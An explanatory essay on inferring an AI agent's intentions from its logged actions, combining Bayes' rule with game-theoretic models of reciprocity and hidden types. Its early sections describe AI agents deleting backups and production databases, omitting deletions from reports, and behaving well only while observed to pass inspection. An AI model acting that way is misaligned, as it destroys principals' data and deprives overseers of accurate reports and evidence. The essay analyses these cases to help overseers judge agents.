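# Inferring an AI agent's intentions from its observed actions in multi-stage interactions

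## What it means to infer an intention from an action

Intention inference is the attempt to work out what someone was trying to achieve by looking at what they did. Criminal courts do it when they distinguish murder from accidental killing, and game theorists have built formal models of it for players who observe one another's moves. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal with access to the logs can usually find out what the agent did, but the agent's purpose is harder to determine because no log entry reliably records it.

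An agent's intention here means the outcome it chose an action to bring about, which may differ from the actual outcome. This definition concerns what the choice depended on, so it leaves open whether a program has feelings or awareness.

In a hypothetical case, a principal tells an AI agent to tidy a project folder. The agent does a lot of harmless tidying but also deletes the principal's backup.

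### Five explanations for one deletion

At least five explanations fit the deletion.

1. Harm was the aim. The agent deleted the backup so that the principal would lose it.
2. Harm was a means to another aim. The agent had made changes to the project that it was set on keeping, and without a backup the principal could not undo them.
3. The agent foresaw the harm and accepted it. The folder was over its storage limit, the backup was the largest thing in it, and the principal's loss carried no weight in the choice.
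4. The agent made a mistake. It took the backup for a stray duplicate.
5. Help went wrong. The agent knew what the file was and deleted it for the principal's benefit, perhaps because it contained old passwords, in the false belief that a newer backup existed elsewhere.

A clearer file name would have stopped the mistaken agent but not the helpful one, which meant to delete the backup and was wrong only about what the principal would lose.

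Moral philosophers have argued for centuries over the line between harm as a means and harm merely foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die. The same distinction applies to an agent that deletes a backup, either to make its changes permanent or to free disk space. A useful test is to imagine that the principal had kept a second copy somewhere. The deletion would still have freed disk space, but it would not have made the changes permanent.

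Intended harm is hard to distinguish from a side effect when the harm is very closely tied to the means. Suppose an agent deletes a backup so that nobody can undo its changes. One could argue that it intended only to make the changes permanent, and that the loss of the backup was a regrettable side effect. This argument seems contrived, but it is hard to rule out on principle. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they have not settled it.

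Definitions of intent in AI research differ on whether side effects count. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) follows the law in counting a side effect as "obliquely" intended if it was extremely likely, whereas the main definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) excludes side effects. An agent that destroyed the backup as a side effect of freeing disk space therefore intended the loss in the legal sense but not in the narrower one. For the principal, the label probably matters less than the prediction that such an agent will do the same again whenever the harm does not interfere with its goals. On the 2021 paper's account, intention also does not require success. An agent that tried to destroy the backup but hit a write-protected disk still had the intention, even though it did no harm.

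People are also biased when they sort such cases. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to call a result intentional when we disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track workman to spare a rare wildflower. Many would want to say that he intended the death. They would not say this of someone who diverted the trolley to save five other workmen, although the death plays the same causal role in both stories. A principal who has just lost a backup would probably find this bias hard to resist.

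### Players, types and beliefs

Game theory provides terms for making this guess more carefully. A player is anyone whose choices affect the result, here the principal and the agent. A player's type is a private characteristic that the others can only infer, such as goodwill or spite. Battigalli's (2026) Bocconi University lecture, *Multistage Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, lists traits, tastes and private information among the things a type can represent. In a multi-stage game with observed actions, players move in rounds and see all earlier moves before choosing again. An AI agent's work comes close to this if the principal reads the log between tasks.

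An agent's type, such as benevolent or spiteful, lasts through the whole game, whereas an intention belongs to one act. A benevolent agent can intend harm as a means, as a surgeon does when amputating a leg to help the patient, and a spiteful agent can delete a backup by mistake, without intending any harm.

Only a player's own moves should change what others believe about that player's type, at least when the players' types are independent. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, makes this a formal condition. Suppose an agent deletes one copy of a project, and a colleague happens to wipe the only other copy that same week. The colleague's action makes the principal's loss far worse but doesn't change the evidence about the agent.

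Players also hold beliefs about each other. A first-order belief concerns what others will do, and a second-order belief concerns what others believe. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, give an example in which a second-order belief decides the move. A teacher asks a yes/no question of a student who does not know the answer. Her payoff is 5 for a right guess and −2 for passing. A wrong guess gives her −5 if her classmate is also ignorant and −15 if the classmate knows the answer. With an even chance of being right, her expected payoff from guessing is 0 if she believes the classmate is ignorant and −5 if she believes the classmate knows, so she guesses in the first case and passes in the second.

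Types separate when they make different moves, so an observer can infer the type from the move, and pool when they make the same move, which reveals nothing about the type. Many cases fall in between, as in a three-card poker game that Battigalli works through. A player holding the queen sees the opponent bet. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the king or the jack. The opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability *q*, so the probability that the bet comes from a jack is *q*/(*q* + 1). That is zero if the opponent never bets with the jack, and one half, the same as before the bet, if the opponent always does.

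### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability that an observer gives to a hypothesis before seeing an action, and the posterior is the probability after seeing it. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hostile agent *H*, a well-meaning agent *W* and an action *a*, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(H\mid a)}{P(W\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid H)}{P(a\mid W)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(W)}.$$

The posterior odds that an agent is hostile, given an action it took, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that action is from a hostile agent than from a well-meaning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* builds its account on such ratios because using them doesn't require estimating how probable the action was overall, which is usually the hardest number to get.

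Made-up numbers can illustrate how to weigh the deletion as evidence of hostility. If one agent in a hundred is hostile, the prior odds of hostility are 1 to 99. If a hostile agent would delete the backup with probability 0.5, and a well-meaning one would do so through error or misplaced zeal with probability 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 25. The posterior odds are then 25 to 99, so the probability of hostility is 25/124, or about 20%. The agent probably meant well, even though the deletion looks damning, because hostile agents are rare. If only one agent in a thousand were hostile, the probability of hostility after the same deletion would be about 2%.

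The agent then submits a report that omits the deletion. Suppose a hostile agent would omit it with probability 0.5 and a well-meaning one with probability 0.05. The ratio of 10 raises the odds of hostility to 250 to 99, a probability of about 72%.

Reporting the deletion would have made the agent seem less likely to be hostile. On the same numbers, a hostile agent reports the deletion half the time and a well-meaning one 95% of the time, so an honest report modestly lowers the probability of hostility, from 20% to about 12%. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, mistook a live database for a test one, destroyed it, and reported both the loss and its own fault.

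The categories "hostile" and "well-meaning" don't cover all five explanations, because the agent that wanted disk space and did not care about the principal is neither. Suppose such indifferent agents have a prior of 5%, taken from the well-meaning agents' share, and delete backups with probability 0.3. After the deletion alone, the probability of hostility is about 13%, indifference 39% and goodwill 48%. A principal who considered only hostility and goodwill would have missed the second most likely explanation. The principal also can't be sure that three categories are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that probabilities calculated over a list of rival explanations are upper bounds, since an explanation that nobody has thought of can only take probability away from those on the list.

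### Two suspicious acts with one cause

The step from 20% to 72% multiplies 25 by 10, which assumes that the deletion and the omission are independent given the agent's type. That is, once we know whether the agent is hostile, knowing that it deleted the backup doesn't help us predict whether its report will be complete. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate conditional independence with a dog that barks more when its owner, Carol, is out. Carol is home more often in the evening, so the dog tends to bark less then. But if we already know whether Carol is home, knowing the hour doesn't help us predict whether the dog will bark.

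The deletion case may well not be like that. Suppose that nine in ten well-meaning deletions come from one misunderstanding, in which the agent took the backup for a duplicate. An agent in that position does not know that there is anything to confess, and leaves the file out of its report half the time. The other tenth omit it at the old rate of 0.05. The probability of an omission from a well-meaning agent *that has deleted the backup* is then

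$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.05=0.455.$$

The likelihood ratio for the omission falls from 10 to about 1.1, so the posterior rises from 20% to only 22%, instead of 72%. The omission adds almost no evidence because the misunderstanding that explains the deletion also explains the omission.

The hostile side needs the same care. If an agent that has destroyed a backup out of spite conceals the fact nine times in ten, and not half the time, the ratio comes back up to about 2 and the posterior to a third. What the principal needs at every step is the probability of the latest act given the type *and* everything that happened before it. Battigalli writes Bayes' rule for multi-stage games in just this way. With *θ* for the type, *h* for the history of play, *β* for the probability of an act and *μ* for the observer's belief,

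$$\mu(\theta\mid h,a)=\frac{\beta(a\mid\theta,h)\,\mu(\theta\mid h)}{\sum_{\theta'}\beta(a\mid\theta',h)\,\mu(\theta'\mid h)}.$$

Forensic scientists face the same problem. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, a paper about a criminal appeal, states the odds rule with a single ratio for all the items of evidence together. For cases where nobody can estimate the joint probability, *Honey authenticity*, a paper on laboratory reports about honey, describes the cautious shortcut of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. A principal who followed it would count the deletion, ignore the omission and stay at 20%.

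Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* that Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent to set up a website with a tool that creates and destroys whole server installations. He forgot to upload the file describing what already existed, so the agent built duplicates. He then supplied the file, expecting the agent to continue removing the duplicates. Instead, the agent followed the file and destroyed everything listed in it, including 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. The database and the snapshots were lost through the same misunderstanding, so treating the losses as two independent signs of malice would count the same evidence twice.

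### What further rounds add

More rounds provide more observations, and uneventful rounds are evidence too. Suppose the agent had the chance to do damage in five earlier, similar jobs but never touched a backup, and that the probabilities above apply independently to each job. Each clean job roughly halves the odds that the agent is hostile, so a deletion on the sixth job would leave the probability of hostility at about 0.9%, rather than 20%.

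That calculation assumes that a hostile agent behaves the same way on every job, but an agent that knows it is being judged may not. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* contains a simple case, the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which schooling adds nothing to a worker's output. Suppose half the workers are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2, and a unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling is worth 1, both kinds of worker get exactly 0.4 and earn the average wage of 1.5. A less productive worker ends up with 1.1 after costs, instead of 1, so she studies only to avoid being identified as less productive. Similarly, a hostile agent that expects the principal to read the log has a reason to do clean work while little is at stake. If it does, the five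 clean jobs are weaker evidence than they look.

Later rounds also let the principal ask the agent to explain its action. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) relays an account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, of a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that deleted the company's production database and its backups. When asked to explain, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a staging copy, used for testing. If that is true, the deletion was a mistake. But the reply is another move by the agent under suspicion, and a hostile agent could have written the same thing. The reply also doesn't fit well with the rest of the article. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, but the article describes it misreading a command to "clean up unused resources".

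The evidence on how far we can infer human players' intentions from their actions comes from game-theoretic models of kindness, hidden types and imitation, and from laboratory experiments in which people judge one another's moves. The evidence for AI agents comes from algorithms that recover goals from recorded behaviour, experiments that change one feature of a language model's situation and run the model again, and the investigation of a real incident.

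## Models that judge kindness from beliefs and available alternatives

Payoffs alone cannot show what a player intended. *Reciprocity* (Battigalli, 2025) illustrates this with a two-player game. The first mover can stop, which gives both players €5, or let the second mover choose. She can then take, which leaves €9 for her and €1 for him, or give, which leaves €1 for her and €9 for him. Suppose he lets her choose and she takes. He may have expected this and given up €4 so that she could gain €4, or he may have wrongly expected her to give and wanted €9 for himself at her expense. The moves and payoffs are the same in either case.

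In standard game theory, a player's utility, the number she tries to maximize, depends only on what everyone does. A second mover who wants to repay good intentions doesn't fit this model, because she also cares what the first mover expected when he moved. Adding hidden types doesn't fully fix this. Bjorndahl and colleagues show that a standard game with types cannot represent a player who wants to surprise her opponent, because types have beliefs only about the state of the world, which does not include the moves players are about to make. They give each type an intended strategy, separate from the one the player actually follows, so that other players can have beliefs about what she intends.

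### Beliefs as part of utility

An older remedy is the psychological game, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989. Utility in these games depends directly on beliefs as well as moves, so a model can include players who enjoy surprise or dislike letting others down. Players cannot choose their beliefs to raise their own utility. In equilibrium, each player makes the best moves available given those beliefs, and the beliefs match what the players actually do and think.

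In the 1989 version, only the beliefs players hold before the first move affect utility. This fits poorly with games played in rounds, where a single move can overturn what everyone expected. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg's *Dynamic Psychological Games* (2009) lets beliefs revised during play affect utility too.

Requiring beliefs to be correct has odd consequences. In the €5 game, a second mover who cares enough about repaying kindness will give if the first mover expected her to take, because handing her the choice was then generous, but she will take if he expected her to give. So there is no equilibrium in which he correctly predicts a definite reply. She must sometimes give and sometimes take, with probabilities he predicts correctly.

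### Rabin's measure of kindness

In 1993 Matthew Rabin used psychological games to model reciprocity, the wish to be kind to people who are kind and unkind to people who are unkind. *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) explains that the model starts from what a player believes the other will do. Given that belief, the player in effect chooses from a menu of payoff pairs. Rabin excludes any pair if another on the menu gives one player more without giving the other less. The equitable payoff is the midpoint between the most and the least that the other player could get from the remaining pairs. Giving the other player more than the equitable payoff is kind, and giving less is unkind.

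A player with only one option is therefore neither kind nor unkind, however much the other player gains from it.

Rabin's model treats a game as if both players chose complete plans at the same time. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) uses a sequential prisoner's dilemma to show why this is a problem. Each player cooperates or defects, and the second mover sees the first move before she chooses. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Rabin's model permits an equilibrium in which the first mover cooperates and the second mover plans to cooperate whatever he does. Because he cooperates, she never has to act on her plan to cooperate after a defection. The model doesn't require that she would want to, and someone who repays unkindness with unkindness surely wouldn't.

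### Kindness at every stage

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's own model requires sensible choices after every possible history of play. It builds up a player's utility in four steps.

The first ingredient is the equitable payoff. Write $a_i$ for what player *i* does, $b_i$ for what *i* believes the other player *j* will do, and $\pi_j$ for *j*'s material payoff, such as money. Then

$$\pi_j^{e}(b_i)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{a_i}\pi_j(a_i,b_i)+\min_{a_i\in E_i}\pi_j(a_i,b_i)\Big],$$

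where $E_i$ contains *i*'s efficient strategies. A strategy is inefficient if some other strategy would never leave either player worse off, whatever *j* does, and would sometimes leave one of them better off. Without this restriction, threats that nobody would carry out could make ordinary behaviour look generous. Suppose the first mover in the prisoner's dilemma could also wreck the game and leave each player with −1,000. The midpoint for the second mover would fall to about −500, and a plain defection would count as an enormous favour. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger admit that they see no deep reason for using the midpoint instead of some other point in between.

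Kindness is what *i* means to give *j*, minus the equitable payoff:

$$\kappa_{ij}=\pi_j(a_i,b_i)-\pi_j^{e}(b_i).$$

Perceived kindness, $\lambda_{iji}$, is *i*'s estimate of how kind *j* is being to *i*. The calculation is the same with the roles swapped, but *i* cannot see what *j* expected, so *i* has to use a second-order belief. Utility then combines the pieces:

$$U_i=\pi_i+Y_i\,\kappa_{ij}\,\lambda_{iji}.$$

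The sensitivity parameter $Y_i$ is zero for someone who cares only about material payoffs. For everyone else, the product adds to utility when the two kindness terms have the same sign, so they gain utility both from repaying kindness and from taking revenge.

### The prisoner's dilemma worked through

Suppose the first mover believes that the second mover will return cooperation and punish defection. Under that belief, cooperating gives the second mover a payoff of 2, and defecting gives the second mover 1. The equitable payoff is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting has a kindness of −1/2.

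Once he has cooperated, she can leave him with 2 by cooperating or with 0 by defecting. The midpoint is 1, so returning his cooperation has kindness 1 and defecting has kindness −1. If she believes that he expected her to return it, her utilities are

$$U(\text{cooperate})=2+\tfrac12Y,\qquad U(\text{defect})=3-\tfrac12Y.$$

She returns his cooperation if her sensitivity is at least 1. If he defects, she defects at any sensitivity. Whatever he expected her to do, his defection leaves her with at most 1, and cooperation would have left her with at least 2. His defection is therefore unkind, and she has both monetary and reciprocal reasons to defect.

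The threshold of 1 depends on his expectations. If he thought she would return cooperation with probability *p*, he expected his cooperation to give her 3 − *p*, and its kindness was 1 − *p*/2. She returns it if *Y*(2 − *p*) is at least 1, so a sensitivity of 1/2 is enough if he was certain she would exploit him. A second mover with a sensitivity of 0.8 would cooperate if he was certain she would exploit him and defect if he was certain she would cooperate. In equilibrium, she cooperates with probability 3/4. His cooperation therefore counts as less kind the more he expects her to return it, which is an odd feature of a theory of reciprocity, but not an absurd one.

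High sensitivities don't guarantee cooperation either. Suppose the first mover believes that the second mover expects him to defect. After a defection she could leave him with 3 or with 1, and she plans to leave him with 1, so he gives her plan a kindness of −1. Cooperating is then worth 2 − *Y*/2 to him and defecting 1 + *Y*/2, where *Y* is now his sensitivity. If *Y* is at least 1, there is an equilibrium in which he defects and each player is unkind because each believes the other is, even though she would have returned his cooperation.

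### How beliefs change during play

These calculations need a rule for what players believe after a move. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, players assign probability 1 to the moves that have actually happened and keep their earlier beliefs about the rest of the game. They also treat each past move as deliberate. If the second mover was certain that the first mover would cooperate and he defects, she does not consider the possibility that he defected by mistake. The model needs this assumption to produce retaliation, but the assumption prevents it from accounting for mistakes.

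*Perfect Sequential Reciprocity and Dynamic Consistency* (Penta, 2008) shows that the rule can make a player's preferences at one stage conflict with his preferences at another. In the paper's example, player 1 can stop and get 0, or continue. If he continues, player 2 can end the game, which gives him 5, or pass the move back. If she passes it back, he chooses between (2, −2) and (−1, −3), where his payoff is listed first.

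In one equilibrium he stops at once, although continuing and taking the 2 would give him a higher payoff. At the start, he believes that she expects him to stop, so he sees her plan to pass the move back as neither helping nor harming him, which gives it a kindness of 0. At that point he would prefer to get the 2. But if she did pass the move back, the rule would make him treat her as having expected him to continue and then choose −1. Passing would then seem like choosing to leave him with −1 when he could have had 5, a kindness of −3. With a sensitivity above 1, he would give up 3 to reduce her payoff by 1. He knows that he would do this, so he stops at the start.

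Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accept such preference reversals. They argue that if a player could bind himself in advance, the game should include that option. Penta attributes the reversals to the updating rule rather than to reciprocity, and argues that the kindness of a plan should depend on what the player would believe when carrying it out. The proposed refinement keeps only equilibria that survive when every player makes every available move with some tiny probability, so that no point in the game is a complete surprise. Battigalli instead changes the utility function so that a player's kindness depends on the beliefs he or she held at the start of the game. Others can learn more about those beliefs as they watch, but their own preferences no longer reverse. Battigalli adds that reversals may be realistic, which seems right, since people who plan to stay calm sometimes lose their temper.

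In *Belief-updating rule and sequential reciprocity*, Jiang and Wu (2019) question whether players should use the latest version of every belief when judging kindness. Their rule distinguishes the beliefs that need updating for this purpose from those that don't. In a University of Essex doctoral thesis, *Essays on Conditional Cooperation*, Shi (2025) interprets this as an objection about games with more than two players.

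With three players, the 2004 rule can judge kindness by hindsight. Suppose Ann can set up a project for Ben, who gains 4 if Carl does his part and loses 2 if Carl doesn't. Without the project, Ben gets 0. Ann is sure Carl will do his part, so setting up the project has kindness 2. But Carl doesn't. Under the 2004 rule, Ben then treats Ann as having expected this, so the payoffs she could have given him become −2 and 0, and her kindness drops to −1. A better rule would update Ben's belief about Carl but not his belief about what Ann expected when she acted.

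### Chance and responsibility

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory leaves out chance moves. Alexander Sebald's *Attribution and Reciprocity* (2010) extends the theory to include them, so that it can separate what a player is responsible for from what is due to chance.

Suppose a first mover picks one of two boxes for someone else. Box A pays her €8 with probability 0.9 and €2 with probability 0.1, and box B reverses these probabilities. On average, box A pays her €7.40 and box B pays €2.60. Picking box A has a kindness of 2.4 because its average is €2.40 above the €5 midpoint. The choice is still kind if box A happens to pay only €2. If a coin flip picks the box instead, he has made no choice, so under a theory based purely on intentions she has no reason to reward or punish him.

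People seem to judge kindness somewhat more harshly than Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula predicts. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine someone dividing 10 francs with them and to rate each division from −100, the most unkind, to +100. An offer of 2 francs scored −71.9 on average when the divider could have chosen any whole number of francs. It scored −31.5 when the divider had no other option, and −9.1 when the only alternatives were even worse for the student. The formula would give 0 with no alternatives and a positive number when 2 francs was the best offer available. The ratings stayed negative, so the students apparently disliked getting less than the other person even when nobody had meant them harm. The students were rating hypothetical divisions and made no choices with money at stake.

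Falk and Fischbacher therefore multiply an outcome by an intention:

$$\varphi=\vartheta\,(\pi_i-\pi_j).$$

The outcome term is how much more player *i* gets than player *j*, so an equal split is neutral. The intention factor $\vartheta$ is 1 if *j* could have been less generous when the outcome favours *i*, or more generous when it doesn't. Otherwise it equals $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. Someone with $\varepsilon=0$ cares only about intended unfairness, while someone with $\varepsilon=1$ cares only about the result. Only players' initial beliefs enter their utility, so the model avoids the dispute over belief revision.

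In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. Falk and Fischbacher illustrate their model with a weight of 2 on reciprocity and $\varepsilon=0.2$. With these values, a responder accepts an offer of one tenth with a probability of about 7% if the proposer chose it and about 35% if a random draw produced it.

The simple midpoint also does not explain why the students rated an offer of 2 francs at −70.6 when the divider could have offered 5 or 8 instead, but at only −47.7 when the only alternative was 8. The midpoint is 5 in both cases, so the 2004 formula gives the same kindness, −3. The students seem to have thought it unreasonable to expect the divider to keep only 2, and a fuller version of Falk and Fischbacher's model allows for this.

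### The paradox of trust

Isoni and Sugden test these theories on a simple trust game. The first mover can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send. If he sends, the second mover can keep, which gives him −1 and her 3, or return, which gives each of them 1. Two people could plausibly send and return, each correctly expecting the other to do so. She would also plausibly be less generous if she were given the same choice without any action by him. This looks like a typical case of reciprocity.

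Rabin's model rules out an outcome in which the sender sends the money, sure that the receiver will return it, and she does. With that belief, he is choosing between 0 for each player if he holds the money and 1 for each if he sends it. Holding is wasteful, so the model excludes it when judging his kindness. Only one pair of payoffs remains, which gives sending a kindness of 0. The receiver therefore has no kindness to repay, and she keeps the money. Falk and Fischbacher's model reaches the same result for a different reason. The sender expects an equal outcome, which the model treats as neutral.

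Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model allows trust because its efficiency test does not depend on what the players believe. Holding counts as efficient because it would leave him better off than sending if she kept. The equitable payoff is then 1/2, sending has kindness 1/2, and she returns if her sensitivity is at least 2.

Isoni and Sugden think this escape is arbitrary. Suppose keeping gives him 0.5 and her −0.5. He then gains by sending whatever she does, and she gains by returning, so sending is simply the sensible choice. But if she kept, she would be better off had he held, so holding counts as efficient and sending still has kindness 1/2. If her payoff from keeping is instead 0.5, holding becomes inefficient and the kindness of sending drops to 0. She has no reason to keep in either version, yet her payoff from keeping determines whether sending counts as kind.

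They argue that trust is not a form of kindness, because kindness is a free gift, whereas a trusting person expects to gain. They imagine a worker whose employer pays above the going rate in the hope of extra effort. She could reasonably answer that the employer acted out of self-interest and that she may do the same. They think trustworthy people are motivated by reciprocal cooperation, the wish to do one's part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, provided the others do theirs. Sugden had modelled this motive in 1984 for contributions to public goods. If they are right, an observer should judge a trusting move by whether the first mover meant both players to gain, rather than by how much he sacrificed.

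Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger replied in *Modelling Kindness* (2019) with a new definition of efficiency. Shi reports that the new definition leaves the paradox unresolved, although Shi is defending a rival one.

A more promising repair is to judge the first mover's options by what a self-interested second mover would do. Isoni and Sugden mention a 2017 proposal of this sort by Roel, and Shi's thesis develops another, in which the second mover also hurts the first mover if doing so doesn't lower her own payoff. In the original trust game, a self-interested second mover keeps, so holding is efficient and sending is kind. In both altered games she returns, so holding is inefficient and sending has kindness 0, whatever she would get by keeping. This removes the anomaly but not the deeper complaint, because the first mover still gets credit for kindness when he sends expecting a profit.

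Shi also splits kindness into two parts. Intentional kindness compares a gift with a weighted average of what the giver could have given, with more weight on the options that have higher payoffs for the giver. Consequential kindness lowers a player's utility whenever he or she ends up with less than the other player. The weighted average accounts for the giver's sacrifice, which Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 model leaves out. Suppose mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gave the first mover 1.9 instead of 1 and still gave the second mover 1. The first mover would then give up a nearly sure 1.9 by cooperating. His cooperation has kindness 1/2 in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model either way, but with Shi's weights it rises from about 0.27 to about 0.48. A weakness of these weights is that they are exponentials of the payoffs, so counting in cents instead of euros would change the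 judgment of kindness unless one also rescaled the formula.

### One offer with two purposes

All these models take the players' sensitivities as known, and their equilibria require correct beliefs. Given both, the models yield a definite judgment of a single act. A small ultimatum game from Battigalli's slides shows how much that judgment depends on the assumed sensitivities and beliefs. The first mover can split €10 evenly, which ends the game, or claim €9 and offer the second mover €1. The second mover can accept or reject this greedy offer, and if she rejects it, both get nothing.

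Battigalli's formulas imply a threshold of 4/9 for the first mover's sensitivity. Below it, he makes the greedy offer only if he expects her to accept, and he does it for the money. Above it, he makes the greedy offer only if he expects her to reject it. He regards the expected rejection as unkind, and gives up a safe €5 to make sure she gets nothing. If he expects her to accept, he regards that as kind and splits the money evenly rather than answer kindness with greed. An observer needs to know or infer his sensitivity to tell from the greedy offer whether he wanted the money or wanted to hurt her.

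## Models in which moves reveal a hidden type

An observer who doesn't know a player's sensitivity has to estimate it from the player's moves. Players in experiments have the same problem. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016) point out in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* that subjects drawn at random from a population cannot know one another's psychological preferences.

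Games of incomplete information treat a player's hidden preferences as a type, which chance draws from a distribution that all players know. In some models the type is goodwill towards other players, and in others it is a readiness to repay what other players do, so the same friendly move can be evidence of different things depending on the model.

### Goodwill and spite as types

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player a private coefficient $a$ between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists and negative for spiteful players. If $u$ is a player's money income, player *i* maximizes

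$$v_i=u_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{a_i+\lambda a_j}{1+\lambda}\,u_j .$$

The fraction is the weight that *i* puts on *j*'s income. It depends on *i*'s own coefficient and, to a degree set by $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1), on *j*'s. Player *i* can't see *j*'s coefficient, so *i* uses the coefficient's expected value given *j*'s moves. A generous move therefore makes the other player expect more generosity later and care more about the player who made it. Levine's players want to know whether their opponents are "nice people", and the model doesn't need a definition of a fair payoff.

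Levine estimated the types from ultimatum games that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, using only the last of ten rounds and scaling the money to $10. Of 130 proposers, 28% demanded about $5 for themselves, 52% about $6 and 20% about $7 or more. Levine assigned one type to each demand. Responders accepted every $5 demand, 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the $7 demands. He inferred that spiteful responders reject $6 demands, while normal responders accept them and are indifferent between accepting and rejecting $7 demands.

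A normal responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand. Accepting gives her $3 and the proposer $7, while rejecting gives both nothing, so her weight on his income must be −3/7. Suppose $\lambda$ were zero, so that she felt this way about everyone. Responders accept a $6 demand with probability 0.8 and a $7 demand with probability 0.65. As a proposer, she would then value a $6 demand at 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7), or $3.43, and a $7 demand at 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7), or $3.71. She would demand $7, but normal players demand $6. Levine concludes that fixed attitudes cannot explain the data. Part of her hostility must be a reaction to the spite that the $7 demand reveals.

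A range of coefficients fits the ultimatum data, and Levine chose "somewhat arbitrarily" from it: −0.9 for spiteful players, −0.22 for normal ones and 0.45 for $\lambda$. The altruists' coefficient comes from a centipede game that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran. Two players take turns, and whoever moves can either end the game by taking 80% of a pot or pass, which doubles the pot. At the fourth and last move, the second player can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other player gets $6.40. About 18% passed, fewer than the 28% who should be altruists, so Levine assumes that altruists are indifferent at this point, which gives them a coefficient of 2/7, or about 0.29.

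These estimates imply the following weights on another player's income.

| Type | Share | Coefficient | Towards an average stranger | Towards a known altruist | Towards a known spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 | −0.90 |

Even an altruist turns slightly hostile towards someone who is known to be spiteful, and a normal player never quite wishes anyone well.

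### What one pass reveals

In the centipede data, 51% of second players passed at their first move. On Levine's reading, this includes all the altruists and none of the spiteful players, so about 44% of normal players must have passed. With the estimated shares as the prior, the probability that a player who passes is altruistic is

$$\frac{0.28\times1}{0.28\times1+0.52\times0.44+0.20\times0}\approx0.55 .$$

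One pass raises the probability of goodwill from 28% to 55%. A normal opponent then weights the passer's income at −0.13 instead of −0.22.

The other 45% of passers are normal players, who pass because they expect to make money from it. The 55% figure is also uncertain. Levine calculates that passing is worth 9 cents more to a normal player than taking. If all normal players passed, the posterior would be only 0.28/0.80, or 35%.

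Levine's model fits the early rounds of the centipede game well even with no parameters left to adjust. Players lose about 1.5 cents per game by departing from its predictions, compared with 14.5 cents for a model in which everyone is selfish.

In some games, moves reveal nothing about a player's goodwill. Roth and colleagues also had nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. A spiteful buyer can't stop the sale by bidding low, because someone else will buy the object. Levine shows that in some equilibria spiteful and altruistic buyers bid alike, so an observer can't infer a buyer's type from the bid. In the experiment, prices rose to $9.95 or $10, as they would with selfish buyers.

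Levine also reports evidence against the model. It predicts that nobody gives money away in a dictator game, where one player decides how much to hand over, but people do. In a one-shot public goods experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, players could hurt one another but had no earlier moves to react to. Very few hurt anyone, although a fifth of the population in Levine's model is strongly spiteful. Levine accepts this as evidence that people retaliate for what others have done, as well as responding to the types that moves reveal.

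### Anger once selfishness is proven

*Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (Rotemberg, 2006) objects that the people in Levine's model are far too spiteful. It calculates that 72% of them would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would pay more than 95 cents, which it says should lead to massive vandalism. Levine's formula actually puts these amounts at about 22 and 69 cents for an average stranger, but the objection still holds. In experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, 73% of subjects gave up 100 units so that someone else could gain 400, which none of Levine's three types would do for a stranger.

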